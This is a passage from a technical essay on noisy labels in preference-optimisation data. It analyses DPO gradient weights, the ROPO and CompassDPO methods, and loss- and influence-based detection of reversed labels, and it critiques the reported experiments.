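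The gradient weight explains how a few wrong labels can move a model away from the true preference. In the example with 90% agreement and 10% reversals, 82 of every 100 labels favour the better response. At the best fit, each of these has a weight σ(−m) of 0.18, and each of the 18 opposing labels has a weight of 0.82. The total weight on each side is about 14.8 (82 × 0.18 = 18 × 0.82), so the two sides cancel and the model stays at 82%. If every label had the same weight whatever the margin, the 82 labels would outweigh the 18 and the margin would keep growing.

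This balance requires the model to treat the 100 comparisons alike. But most datasets contain each pair once, with a single label, and a flexible model can learn features that identify the individual pair, so that no other comparison offsets a wrong label. The reversed pair keeps a weight close to 1 as long as the model's prediction strongly contradicts its label, so training keeps moving the model toward that label until it fits. In the limit, the loss on every pair approaches zero, and the gap between correct and reversed pairs closes.

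Gui and colleagues see the same limit for classifiers, because their theorem assumes unlimited data and real datasets are finite. They expect the condition to hold for only some of the examples after a warm-up period, which would still let the small-loss criterion pick out a small, mostly clean set. When Liang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TL;DR, the distributions of DPO loss on reversed and unaltered pairs were similar and became more similar as training went on.

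There is also no separation at the start of training. The uniform 50% of the first step is 32 points from the best fit of 82%, which is exactly the largest error the condition allows. Any useful gap has to open after the start and before memorisation closes it. The theorem can't be used to predict when that happens, because it measures distance from the best fit, not training steps. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* instead analyses a finite number of training steps without assuming convergence.

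### The ROPO loss

If DPO's weight is the problem, one remedy is to change it. ROPO replaces σ(−m) in the gradient with

w(m) = 4α/(1 + α)² · [σ(−m) + α σ(−m) σ(m)]

where α is a constant of at least 1. The product σ(−m)σ(m) is largest at m = 0 and falls away on both sides. The fraction in front scales the whole expression so that its peak is 1. Liang and colleagues use α = 14 in their main experiments.

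| Margin m | DPO weight | ROPO weight, α = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

The ROPO weight peaks just below m = 0 and then falls towards about 0.25 on pairs that the model strongly contradicts. Under DPO, a pair with a margin of −4 gets about eight times the weight of one with a margin of 2, whereas under ROPO it gets less weight than the pair at 2. This weighting assumes that a strong contradiction late in training is more often due to a bad label than to a correct pair the model has yet to learn.

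Integrating the gradient gives the loss itself, which splits into two terms:

ROPO loss = 4α/(1 + α)² · [−log σ(m) + α σ(−m)]

The first term is the DPO loss. The second is α times σ(−m), the probability the model gives to the opposite of the label. Unlike the DPO loss, this second term has an upper limit of α.

To see how errors affect the bounded term, write p again for the probability of y₁ being preferred. The average of the bounded term over the recorded labels, leaving out α, is

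Q(1 − p) + (1 − Q)p = Q + (1 − 2Q)p

This is a straight line in p, so its minimum lies at one end: the best p is 1 if Q is above one half and 0 if Q is below it. Random reversals at a rate below one half never move Q across one half, so they don't change the best fit. Liang and colleagues then show that a reversed pair has a higher bounded loss than a correct one as long as the model is within 50 points of this optimum. For DPO, the corresponding distance is 4 or 32 points in the two cases above.

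The comparison overstates the bounded term's advantage, however. A model is within 50 points of the bounded term's optimum of 100% if it gives the better response more than half the probability. In the 60% case, staying within 4 points of DPO's best fit of 54% also means staying above 50%. The boundary is the same in both cases, and the bounded term's allowance is larger because its optimum is further from 50%. The proof also assumes that the judge chose the response the majority prefers. An honest minority judgement has a bounded loss close to 1 at the optimum, just as a reversed pair does.

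The ROPO loss also wouldn't work better than the DPO loss as a score for a model that has already been trained, because both fall steadily as m rises and so rank pairs in the same order. Any advantage must come from training with the ROPO loss, which produces different margins. Liang and colleagues report that reversed pairs were more concentrated among the highest losses after ROPO training than after DPO training.

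ROPO also removes a fixed share of pairs with the highest loss, 20% in the main experiments. To justify this, ROPO treats training as a joint choice of a model and a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair, where the weights must add up to the number of pairs to keep. The total loss is lowest when the pairs with the smallest losses get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, because moving weight from a high-loss pair to a low-loss one always reduces the total. Filtering by loss therefore minimises the total loss, but whether the discarded pairs have wrong labels depends on the separation condition.

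### Why a bounded loss tolerates random errors

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, place ROPO's bounded term in a wider family. They call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K for every margin. The bounded term qualifies, since σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. With random reversals, the expected loss on a pair is

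(1 − η) ℓ(m) + η ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2η) ℓ(m) + ηK

Label errors shrink the average of a symmetric loss by a fixed factor and add a constant, so whichever of two models has the lower average loss on clean labels also has the lower average loss on noisy ones. The DPO loss is not symmetric, because the sum −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) grows with the size of the margin m.

The bounded term provides this robustness but erases the strength of preferences. A response that 51% of judges prefer gets the same target probability, 1, as one that 99% prefer. Liang and colleagues keep a small DPO term partly for this reason. They argue that its "softer" probabilities could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

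The effect of mixing the two terms follows from minimising their average over the recorded labels. The best p then satisfies

(1 − Q)/(1 − p) − Q/p = α(2Q − 1)

| True preference P | Share reversed η | DPO | Bounded term alone | ROPO, α = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 60% | 100% | 88% |
| 60% | 30% | 54% | 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 0 | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 100% | 98% |

With α = 14, ROPO still exaggerates preferences considerably, even on clean data. It also loses some of the bounded term's immunity to reversed labels, since reversing 30% of them lowers its estimate for the 60% case from 88% to 75%.

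How much the exaggeration matters depends on the purpose. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a model will improve on the starting model in true reward if its own reward ranks all the responses correctly, even if the sizes of the gaps are wrong. But finding near-ties in a dataset requires those sizes, and a model trained on the bounded term alone, by design, does not preserve them.

An alternative called rDPO, which Liang and colleagues use as a baseline, preserves the true probabilities by subtracting the expected effect of the errors:

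[(1 − η)(−log σ(m)) − η(−log σ(−m))] / (1 − 2η)

Averaged over random reversals, this equals the DPO loss on clean labels, but only if the developer enters the correct η, which is rarely known.

### Errors with a pattern, and pairs the model cannot learn

All these results assume that labelling errors are random, but errors caused by a shared bias towards long answers are not. Suppose this bias leads annotators to choose a much longer but worse response 60% of the time. For these pairs, the best-fitting DPO model gives the better response only a 40% probability of being preferred. The mislabelled pairs then have a lower loss (0.51) than the correctly labelled ones (0.92). The bounded term makes this worse by pushing the 40% towards zero.

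Nishimori and colleagues extend their result to errors that favour one side. They note that swapping the positions of two responses also swaps the label, so different error rates for the two positions can average out. For example, if the response listed first is truly better in 80% of pairs, and errors reverse none of those labels but half of the others, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. They then treat the data as having 10% symmetric noise.

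This helps little against a bias that depends on content. One of the paper's motivating examples is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. If GPT-4's response is better in 80% of pairs, the average error rate is 20%. But every label is wrong in the pairs where GPT-3.5 did better, which violates the theorem's requirement that error rates stay below one half. A model that learns to favour GPT-4's style will fit all the labels, so the reversed pairs will have low losses like the rest.

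The theory doesn't cover overly hard pairs, because it assumes the model can come close to the best fit on every pair. In the earlier example of two page-long proofs, one of which may divide by zero, suppose that 95% of mathematicians would choose the sound proof and that errors reverse 10% of labels. The best fit gives the sound proof 86%, but a small model that scores tidy layouts highly might give it only 40%, so the correct label would have a loss of 0.92. In the same dataset, a reversed pair with 60% agreement would have a loss of 0.87 at its best fit, so the correct label would look more suspicious than the reversed one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is 46 points off the best fit on the proofs and the theorem's condition allows only 22.

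### What "wrong" means for a near-tie

For two exact ties, P₁ + P₂ − 1 is zero, so no model can be accurate enough to meet the condition. The best-fitting DPO model gives each order a 50% probability, so the loss is 0.69 whether or not an error reversed the label. For example, an annotator who preferred "Ash" as a name for the kitten may have clicked on "Smoky" by accident. The label misrecords the annotator's choice, but it is as good a guide to what people like as the intended label would have been.

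The theory supports using loss as a detector much more strongly if a wrong label means one that most judges would reject. For any given pair, a perfectly fitted model then has a higher loss on the wrong label than on the right one, however small the majority. But nearly half the labels on near-ties are wrong by this definition, even if every annotator was careful.

Liang and colleagues use both meanings. They compared labels from people, two language models and the TL;DR dataset, found agreement of 57% to 76%, and inferred that roughly 25% to 45% of labels were noise. But agreement rates can't distinguish labelling errors from split preferences. Careful judges who never misclick would also agree 57% of the time if their preferences split 69 to 31 on every pair, and 76% of the time if they split 86 to 14.

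In *Robust Preference Optimization*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticise standard alignment methods for assuming that people all have the same preferences. When preferences differ, a model that learns a single ranking will have a high loss on the minority's labels, even though those labels aren't mistakes.

Another approach is to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. *RE-PO* (2026) does this, though its guarantee assumes a perfectly calibrated model and unlimited data. In the error model above, if P is the share of judges who prefer the better response, a label that favours the worse response is a reversal with probability

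Pη / (Pη + (1 − P)(1 − η))

With 10% reversals, this probability is 68% when P is 95%, 50% when P is 90%, and 14% when P is 60%. At an exact tie it is 10%, the same as for any randomly chosen pair. More judges could show that the pair is a tie, but only the original annotator could say whether the label was a mistake.

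## Experiments with deliberately reversed labels

Researchers can't ask the original annotators about every suspicious label, but they can add errors to a dataset and record which pairs they affect. They swap "chosen" and "rejected" in a randomly selected share η of the pairs, train a model on the result, rank all the pairs by loss and count how many of the swapped pairs are near the top. They can also compare the trained models, but this tests whether a method works despite wrong labels, which it might do without finding them.

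### Precision, recall and chance

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are reversed, and recall is the share of reversed pairs that the method flags. Suppose researchers reverse the labels of 200 out of 1,000 pairs and flag the 200 pairs with the highest loss. If 120 of the flagged pairs are reversed, precision and recall are both 60%. If they flag only the top 100 and 80 of those are reversed, precision rises to 80% but recall falls to 40%.

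A random sample contains about the same share of reversed pairs as the whole dataset, so flagging pairs at random gives a precision of η. A precision of 34% would be impressive if 5% of the labels were reversed and worthless if 34% were. The two measures also constrain each other:

precision × share flagged = recall × η

If 40% of labels are reversed, a filter that flags 20% of the data can find at most half of the reversed pairs, even if every pair it flags is reversed.

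On preference data, even a perfectly fitted model would not detect reversed labels with 100% precision, because honest minority judgements have the same high loss as reversed majority ones. If researchers reversed 20% of the labels on close comparisons like those of Rafailov and colleagues, where judges split about 77 to 23, only 46% of the high-loss pairs would be ones they had reversed. For the more lopsided comparisons in the same study, the figure would be 77%.

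Recall is also limited. If the original label was a minority judgement, reversing it produces the label most judges would have picked, and a good model will have a low loss on it.

### Reversed pairs among the highest losses

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO, their method that combines a partly bounded loss with the removal of high-loss pairs. They reversed some labels in TL;DR, trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and examined the 20% of training pairs with the highest loss. About 34% of these pairs had reversed labels when they trained with DPO and ranked pairs by its loss, compared with 60% when they used ROPO's loss.

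Their discussion of these two figures doesn't give the noise rate. The experiments used rates of 20% and 40%, and the figures mean very different things at each rate.

| | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision by chance | 20% | 40% |
| Recall with DPO | 34% | 17% |
| Recall with ROPO | 60% | 30% |
| Share still reversed after removing DPO's top 20% | 16.5% | 41.5% |
| Share still reversed after removing ROPO's top 20% | 10% | 35% |

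The 20% rate seems more likely, because at 40% DPO's ranking would have done worse than picking pairs at random. Reversed pairs would then have to be less common among the high-loss pairs than in the rest of the data.

If 20% of the labels were reversed, filtering by DPO's loss would have caught reversed pairs at 1.7 times the chance rate. It would still make a poor filter, because two thirds of the pairs it removed would have had their original labels, and the share of reversed pairs in the remaining data would have dropped by only 3.5 points. Filtering by ROPO's loss would have halved that share. Its precision of 60% lies between the ceilings of 46% for close comparisons and 77% for lopsided ones, so there may not have been much room for improvement.

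These losses were on pairs the models had trained on, so memorisation had already lowered some of them. Liang and colleagues also changed the reference model between measurements, which complicates their finding that DPO's gap between reversed and unaltered pairs narrowed with training. After one epoch, they measured each margin against the fine-tuned model, as usual. After two epochs, they measured it against the model from the end of the first epoch, so the second set of losses reflected only changes during the second epoch.

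This choice can hide a difference that still exists. Suppose a correct pair's margin, measured from the original starting model, is 1.5 after one epoch and 1.8 after two, while a reversed pair's goes from −0.5 to 0.2. On this measure, the correct pair still has a much lower loss at the end (0.15 against 0.60). Measured over the second epoch alone, the correct pair's margin is 0.3 and the reversed pair's is 0.7, so the reversed pair has the lower loss (0.40 against 0.55). The narrowing that Liang and colleagues observed is consistent with memorisation, but the change of starting model could have caused part of it.

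### Win rates after training on reversed labels

Liang and colleagues' main experiments compared whole training methods on TL;DR, UltraFeedback-binarized and Alpaca Comparison. The last of these contains 52,000 instructions with responses from several models and scores from GPT-4. They reversed none, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' outputs with fixed reference responses. For the two dialogue datasets, these were responses to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and for TL;DR they were the chosen summaries of 500 test posts.

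The table gives win rates in per cent with 0, 20 and 40% of labels reversed.

| Model and dataset | DPO: 0 / 20 / 40% | ROPO: 0 / 20 / 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 91.1 / 88.6 / 87.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 69.8 / 68.3 / 65.8 | 75.4 / 76.3 / 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 | 79.0 / 77.8 / 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 68.9 / 69.4 / 66.7 |
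| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51.1 / 46.1 / 44.7 | 55.9 / 54.4 / 54.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 / 42.4 / 35.2 | 78.8 / 78.0 / 79.2 |

When 40% of the labels were reversed, DPO lost between 4 and 22 points, while ROPO lost at most 3.4 points and, on TL;DR with Llama 2, nothing. One might have expected a larger drop for DPO, because Liang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which ten points of extra noise could cut its win rate by 30%.

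DPO's 90.6% for Mistral on unaltered UltraFeedback is not quite comparable with its other figures. It is the published score of an existing model, Zephyr-7B-β, whereas Liang and colleagues themselves trained the models that scored 86.2% and 82.7%. Differences in training could explain some of the drop from 90.6%.

Most of ROPO's lead on TL;DR was already present with the original labels, at 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama 2. Liang and colleagues infer that the original datasets contain a lot of noise. They may be right, but ROPO also differs from DPO in ways that could help on clean data. Its loss pushes the model towards more extreme preferences, and the method creates new training pairs to replace the ones it removes.

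To replace each discarded pair, ROPO has the model write three new responses to the same prompt. It pairs each new response with each of the two original ones, always labelling the original as chosen, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This keeps prompts that would otherwise be lost because of a bad label. It also trains the model to prefer the dataset's responses to its own, whether or not the discarded label was wrong. A higher win rate for the full method is therefore only indirect evidence that the discarded pairs were mislabelled.

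Three other losses, rDPO, IPO and cDPO, scored below ROPO in every setting. rDPO subtracts the expected effect of random errors. Liang and colleagues tuned its assumed error rate separately for each dataset and noise level, but with 40% of labels reversed it scored only 52.6% on TL;DR with Mistral and 46.0% with Llama 2. IPO uses a squared loss with a fixed target for the margin. At the same noise level on TL;DR, it scored 16 points above DPO with Llama 2 but 4 points below it with Mistral. cDPO is meant to add a small amount of the swapped loss to the DPO loss, but the formula Liang and colleagues print gives the swapped order the larger weight. If they also trained with that formula, it would explain why cDPO scored only 76.3% on unaltered UltraFeedback, 14 points below DPO.

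### More epochs, more damage

With 20% of TL;DR's labels reversed, longer training lowered DPO's win rate and raised ROPO's. With Mistral, DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, while ROPO rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. With Llama 2, DPO fell from 42.4% to 39.2% and ROPO rose from 58.4% to 78.0%. With 40% reversed, DPO barely changed between the second and third epochs, but ROPO gained another 5 points with Mistral and 8 with Llama 2.

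On unaltered TL;DR, a second epoch improved Llama 2's win rate under DPO from 49.0% to 53.6%, so extra training alone does not explain DPO's decline when a fifth of the labels were reversed. One would expect this decline if the model learned general preferences first and the wrong labels later. The main results for TL;DR at 20% noise use DPO's score from the first epoch, so they do not include the decline.

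The decline suggests measuring the loss early in training when using it as a detector. Once a model has learned enough from reversed labels to write worse summaries, its loss is also a less reliable sign of which remaining labels are wrong.

### The contribution of the filter

Testing whether a high loss identifies pairs worth deleting, a narrower question than whether ROPO works, requires a comparison with and without the filter. Liang and colleagues added ROPO's components one at a time for Mistral on UltraFeedback.

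| Method | 0% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Loss and filter | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Loss, filter and new pairs | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

They call the filter the most effective component, but changing the loss produced larger gains in their experiments. With 40% of labels reversed, changing the loss added 3.7 points, removing high-loss pairs added 1.7, and adding the new pairs lowered the result by 0.4. With 20% reversed, changing the loss added 1.4 points and the filter added 0.6. A win rate of 88% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the filter's gains could be due to chance.

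The filter's small gain is less surprising given that ROPO's loss already gives strongly contradicted pairs much less weight than DPO's does, so deleting them changes less. The experiments don't include ordinary DPO with a filter added. That comparison would show how much a developer gains by deleting high-loss pairs without adopting a new loss, which is the most common practical reason to look at the loss.

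The ablation also used UltraFeedback, where DPO with Mistral lost only 8 points at the highest noise level. The filter might matter more on TL;DR, where noise reduced performance more and where the reversed pairs were counted.

Liang and colleagues also tried removing 10% or 30% of the pairs instead of 20%. Removing 20% or 30% worked better than removing 10%. They recommend 20%, because removing more risks discarding good data, and they list the fixed share as a limitation of the method. The best value of α, which sets how much weight ROPO's loss gives to its bounded part, was smaller for dialogue than for summarisation. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because summaries have more objective standards, so wrong labels do more harm.

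### Weakening high-loss pairs without removing them

CompassDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, treats a high loss as weaker evidence than ROPO does. Its first step, which mixes some of the swapped loss into a few strongly negative pairs, gives that loss a weight w between 0 and 1. Differentiating the mixed loss with respect to the margin shows what this does. In place of DPO's weight σ(−m), the pair pulls the model towards its label with a weight of

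σ(−m) − w

At m = −2, a pair with w = 0.5 has a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.88. With w = 1, the weight is −0.12, so training moves the model slightly away from the pair's label.

The method chooses w with a function called sparsemax. Suppose three pairs in a batch of ten have margins of −3, −2.5 and −1, and the others are positive. Sparsemax changes the signs of the negative margins, subtracts a common amount and sets anything below zero to zero, so that the results add up to 1. Here it subtracts 2.25, which leaves 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Liu and colleagues multiply these by 30% of the batch size, or 3, and cap each result at 1. The pairs get w = 1, 0.75 and 0, and the weights of their pulls become −0.05, 0.17 and 0.73. So the most suspicious pair has almost no pull, even though its label has been swapped completely, and the pair with a margin of −1 is unchanged.

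The next step lowers each loss above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way to that value. The size of the reduction depends on how far the loss exceeds the percentile and on how many margins in the batch are negative or small. With the default settings, the method lowers the average high loss at least halfway to the percentile value, before it limits the largest reductions. If the training code treats the percentile value as a constant, a pair whose loss is lowered all the way to it does not affect that update.

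Liu and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs, each labelled to show which response is safer. They flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model, for one epoch. GPT-4.1 mini judged how often the model's answers were safer than the dataset's chosen responses, and a separate classifier, MD-Judge, counted unsafe answers to 798 prompts. The strongest baseline was Dr.DPO, which changes the training objective to reduce the influence of high-loss pairs.

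| Labels flipped | Win rate: DPO / Dr.DPO / CompassDPO | Unsafe answers: DPO / Dr.DPO / CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2 / 57.4 / 59.9% | 57.1 / 17.0 / 13.0% |
| 10% | 45.1 / 56.6 / 58.2% | 60.8 / 19.9 / 17.0% |
| 20% | 43.2 / 54.8 / 56.5% | 66.3 / 24.6 / 18.9% |
| 30% | 41.8 / 52.9 / 55.1% | 69.1 / 32.0 / 22.1% |

CompassDPO came first at every noise level, but its lead over DPO in win rate shrank from 15.7 points with no flipped labels to 13.3 points with 30% flipped. DPO had less improvement to lose, because even with the original labels it had barely raised Pythia's win rate above the 40.2% measured before preference training. Errors already in the original labels probably don't explain most of the 15.7-point lead, since Pan and colleagues' software estimated a noise rate of only 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF. CompassDPO seems to have helped this model for reasons that have little to do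 with wrong labels.

The comparison with Dr.DPO is better evidence of robustness to reversals. CompassDPO gave fewer unsafe answers than Dr.DPO, and the gap grew from 4 points with no labels flipped to 10 points with 30% flipped. Its advantage in win rate stayed at about 2 points.

Liu and colleagues tested the two steps separately and found that capping losses, which makes no judgement about labels, improved the model more than mixing in swapped losses, which treats some pairs as reversed. They conclude that conflicts between labels and margins explain only part of DPO's instability.

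Liu and colleagues also tested when a negative margin can be trusted. When the method started mixing in swapped losses at the first update, with no warm-up period, the model could end up worse than with ordinary DPO. Warm-up periods of 10% to 40% of the training steps gave similar, good results. The amount of mixing mattered less. Limiting it to 5% of the batch already helped, and results were stable up to 40%, but larger limits hurt. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to mixing in swapped losses for pairs whose negative margins came from difficulty or near-ties.

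Using Llama-3.2-3B, they also tested a version of the method that removed the contributions of high-loss pairs altogether instead of capping them. It produced slightly fewer unsafe answers than capping, but it scored lower on MT-Bench and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and it refused more harmless requests. Removal would have looked like an improvement if judged on safety alone, but some of the removed pairs had apparently helped make the model useful.

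### Signals other than the loss

One difficulty with DPO's loss is that it measures only change since the start of training. Perplexity avoids this by measuring how improbable a text is under a language model, as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model gives the one-token answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.1. Their perplexities are 1.7 and 10. If the label marks "Sydney" as the better answer, this difference suggests a mistake even before preference training, when the DPO loss on every pair is still 0.69.

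Averaging over tokens also stops long responses from reaching extreme values just because they are long. But perplexity reflects familiarity as well as quality. A fluent but false answer can have a lower perplexity than a clumsy true one, and a chosen response written in an unusual style will look suspicious however good it is. A developer would still need some trusted labels to set the cut-off, or to check whether the difference in perplexity is related to quality on a given dataset.

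A separate reward model could also provide evidence, but it has not been an obvious improvement. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work that filtered preference data by a reward model's confidence and found this ineffective against randomly reversed labels. A reward model also adds computation and may be wrong about the same subjects where the labels are unreliable.

### Random reversals and real mistakes

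All of these counts and comparisons depend on labels that researchers reversed at random, so an obvious pair was as likely to be reversed as a subtle one. Human annotators probably make most of their mistakes on subtle pairs, where models also have trouble. A detector can therefore have much lower precision on natural errors than on artificial ones.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 600 easy and 400 hard, and exactly 100 of the labels are wrong. The model has learned the easy pairs well, so any reversed label among them has a very high loss. It does no better than chance on the hard pairs, so half of them have moderately high losses whether their labels are right or wrong. A filter flags the 100 pairs with the highest loss.

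| | Random reversals | Errors concentrated on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on easy pairs | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong labels on hard pairs | 40 | 90 |
| Flagged easy pairs, all wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Flagged hard pairs | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong labels among the flagged hard pairs | 4 | about 20 |
| Precision and recall | 64% | about 30% |

Both datasets have the same number of errors, and the model is equally good in both. The filter does well with random reversals because it catches every reversed easy pair. When the errors are on hard pairs, most of the pairs it removes must come from a group in which a high loss does not help identify wrong labels. Its precision is still three times the chance level of 10%, but 70 of the 100 pairs it removes are correctly labelled.

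Real errors could be even harder to find. In this example the model performs at chance on the hard pairs, but if it has learned the annotators' biases, it will do worse than chance.

Random reversals may also exaggerate how much a method improves the trained model. A reversed easy pair strongly contradicts what the model has learned, so its gradient weight under DPO is close to 1. A mislabelled near-tie has a weight of about 0.5, and learning the wrong order does little harm because the two responses are about equally good. A method that protects against random reversals therefore prevents more damage than the same number of natural errors would have caused.

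The design also assumes that every original label is correct. Cao and colleagues criticise standard alignment methods for assuming that their training data is free of noise, and counting reversed pairs relies on the same assumption about the data before the reversals. If the filter flags an original label that an annotator got wrong, the flag counts as a false alarm.

Some of these limits come from reversing labels uniformly. Researchers could instead reverse close comparisons more often than obvious ones, or imitate a known bias by reversing pairs in which the worse response is longer. The 2025 tests of ROPO moved in this direction by including four practical kinds of error. Liang and colleagues report that ROPO outperformed all the baselines under both these errors and random reversals, and that its advantage grew with the noise rate. Such tests are only as realistic as the researchers'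 guess about where annotators go wrong, and checking that guess requires people to re-examine unaltered labels.

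## Observations of unaltered preference data: which pairs are learned late

In an unaltered dataset, nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong, so researchers can't compute precision or recall. They can still record which pairs a model learns late, check whether the same pairs are learned late in other runs, and look for features that these pairs share.

### The same pairs come late in different runs

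Gao and colleagues tested whether how late a pair is learned depends on the pair itself or varies by chance between training runs. They trained four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using DPO on ten different subsets of the training data each. In all 40 runs they recorded the learned step of the same 300 held-out pairs, which is the step after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4. The pairs were learned in a similar order from run to run, which suggests that lateness is not just chance.

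The paper shows this agreement in heat maps but doesn't give a single summary number. The caption's claim of a consistent order covers only runs of the same model, while the main text extends it to different models, so agreement between runs of one model is the safer finding.

The correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 between learned step and held-out loss compare two measures that are each averaged over runs, so they don't measure this agreement. Averaging raises correlations. If the rankings from any two single runs had a correlation of only 0.5, the averages of two sets of ten runs would typically correlate at about 0.91. The two measures are also related by definition. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a loss of 0.51, so a pair's final loss is below 0.51 if the model has learned it by the end of the run, and at least 0.51 otherwise. The high correlations are a good reason to use the measure that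 takes less compute, but they do little to explain why some pairs are learned late.

A stable order is unlikely to be due to chance, but all three causes of a high loss would produce one. A reversed label is the same in every run, so it conflicts each time with what the model learns from the other pairs. Judges remain split over a near-tie whichever subset the model trains on. By this measure, even a perfectly fitted model would never learn a pair with less than about 60% agreement, because its margin on that pair would stay below 0.4. A long sum is difficult for every model in this size range. The ten subsets also shared any systematic bias in the dataset's labels.

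### What a pair does for other pairs

The learned step depends on how training on other pairs changes the margin of this one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, studied the effect in the other direction: how training on this pair changes the loss on others. The direct method would be to retrain the model without the pair and compare the two models on a validation set. For 5,000 pairs that would take 5,001 training runs, so they used an approximation called influence, which needs only gradients:

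influence of a pair = ⟨gradient of the validation loss, gradient of the pair's own loss⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of two vectors, which is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. If a pair's influence is positive, a small training step on it also lowers the validation loss. If it is negative, the step raises the validation loss. (The full formula includes a matrix of second derivatives, which Zhang and colleagues leave out because it is too expensive to compute.)

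With the DPO loss, influence becomes

β σ(−m) · ⟨v, ∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)⟩

where v is the average of β σ(−mᵢ)(∇ log π(yᵢ⁺) − ∇ log π(yᵢ⁻)) over the validation pairs. This is the direction in which the validation pairs would jointly push the model. Influence therefore depends on how strongly the pair pulls, which is the familiar weight σ(−m), and on whether it pulls the same way as the validation pairs. The following made-up values show how different pairs might compare.

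| Pair | Margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Inner product | Influence / β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, not yet learned | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Correct, well learned | 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Near-tie | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, but overly hard | −1 | 0.73 | −0.5 | −0.37 |
| Reversed | −2 | 0.88 | −1 | −0.88 |

An overly hard pair could consist of two page-long proofs, where the flawed proof has the tidier layout. If the preferred response in most validation pairs is the tidier one, training on this pair makes the model worse on those pairs, even though its label is correct. A negative influence is therefore no more specific to wrong labels than a high loss is.

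Zhang and colleagues drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, for five epochs and computed the influence of every training pair after each epoch. For the Llama model, each computation took about ten hours on an H100 GPU. They then split the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training from the same checkpoint on each third separately.

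- On the low third, the test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- On the middle third, the test loss fell steadily and the average margin rose.
- On the high third, the test loss fell and then rose again, while the average margin kept rising.

The last result is possible because average margin and average loss can rise together, even though a higher margin means a lower loss on any single pair. Two test pairs with margins of 1 and 1 have an average margin of 1 and an average loss of 0.31. If training changes the margins to 6 and −1, the average margin rises to 2.5 and the average loss to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted, improving on a few pairs while getting worse on many others. They saw the same patterns when they used overlapping groups, each containing 60% of the pairs.

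The low third does harm partly because pairs with negative influence are defined as those whose gradients raise the validation loss, and the test pairs came from the same dataset as the validation pairs. Zhang and colleagues infer from the training curves that the low third is probably noisy or ambiguous, but correct pairs that harm the training of a billion-parameter model would produce the same curves.

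The overfitting on the high third is more surprising. The paper attributes it to imperfect validation labels, which make extreme influence scores unreliable, and models this by adding an independent error to each pair's true influence. But under that model, the pairs with the highest measured influence would usually still have the highest true influence on average, only with a smaller lead over the middle third. Another possibility is that the pairs closest to the average validation direction resemble one another, so that training on them alone pushes a few features too far.

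### From influence back to loss

Early in training, high-loss pairs mostly had low influence. In the Llama model, the correlation between a pair's margin and its influence reached 0.67 at an early checkpoint. By the fifth epoch it had dropped to 0.06, so training loss was by then almost useless for predicting a pair's influence. Memorisation would explain the drop, because as margins rise on both mislabelled and correct pairs, the weight σ(−m) shrinks the influence of both towards zero.

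Held-out loss has a closer connection to influence. Suppose a model with weights θ takes one small step of size η on the validation set. The loss on a pair outside that set then falls by approximately

ℓ(before) − ℓ(after) ≈ η × influence

Zhang and colleagues use this relation to justify a cheaper substitute for influence, on which they base a method for selecting data. It also has a consequence for held-out loss. If the step begins at the starting model, the loss before it is 0.69 for every pair, and the loss after it is the held-out loss under a barely trained scoring model. This gives

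influence at the start ≈ (0.69 − held-out loss) / η

Under this approximation, the pairs with the highest held-out loss are exactly those with the lowest influence at the start of training. Real scoring models are trained for hundreds of steps, so the match will be looser in practice. Even so, the pairs that Gao and colleagues call difficult probably overlap a good deal with the low third in this study.

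### A shared order and different values

The two papers seem to disagree about what makes a pair difficult. Gao and colleagues describe a learning order that different models share, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that the same pair can help one model and harm another.

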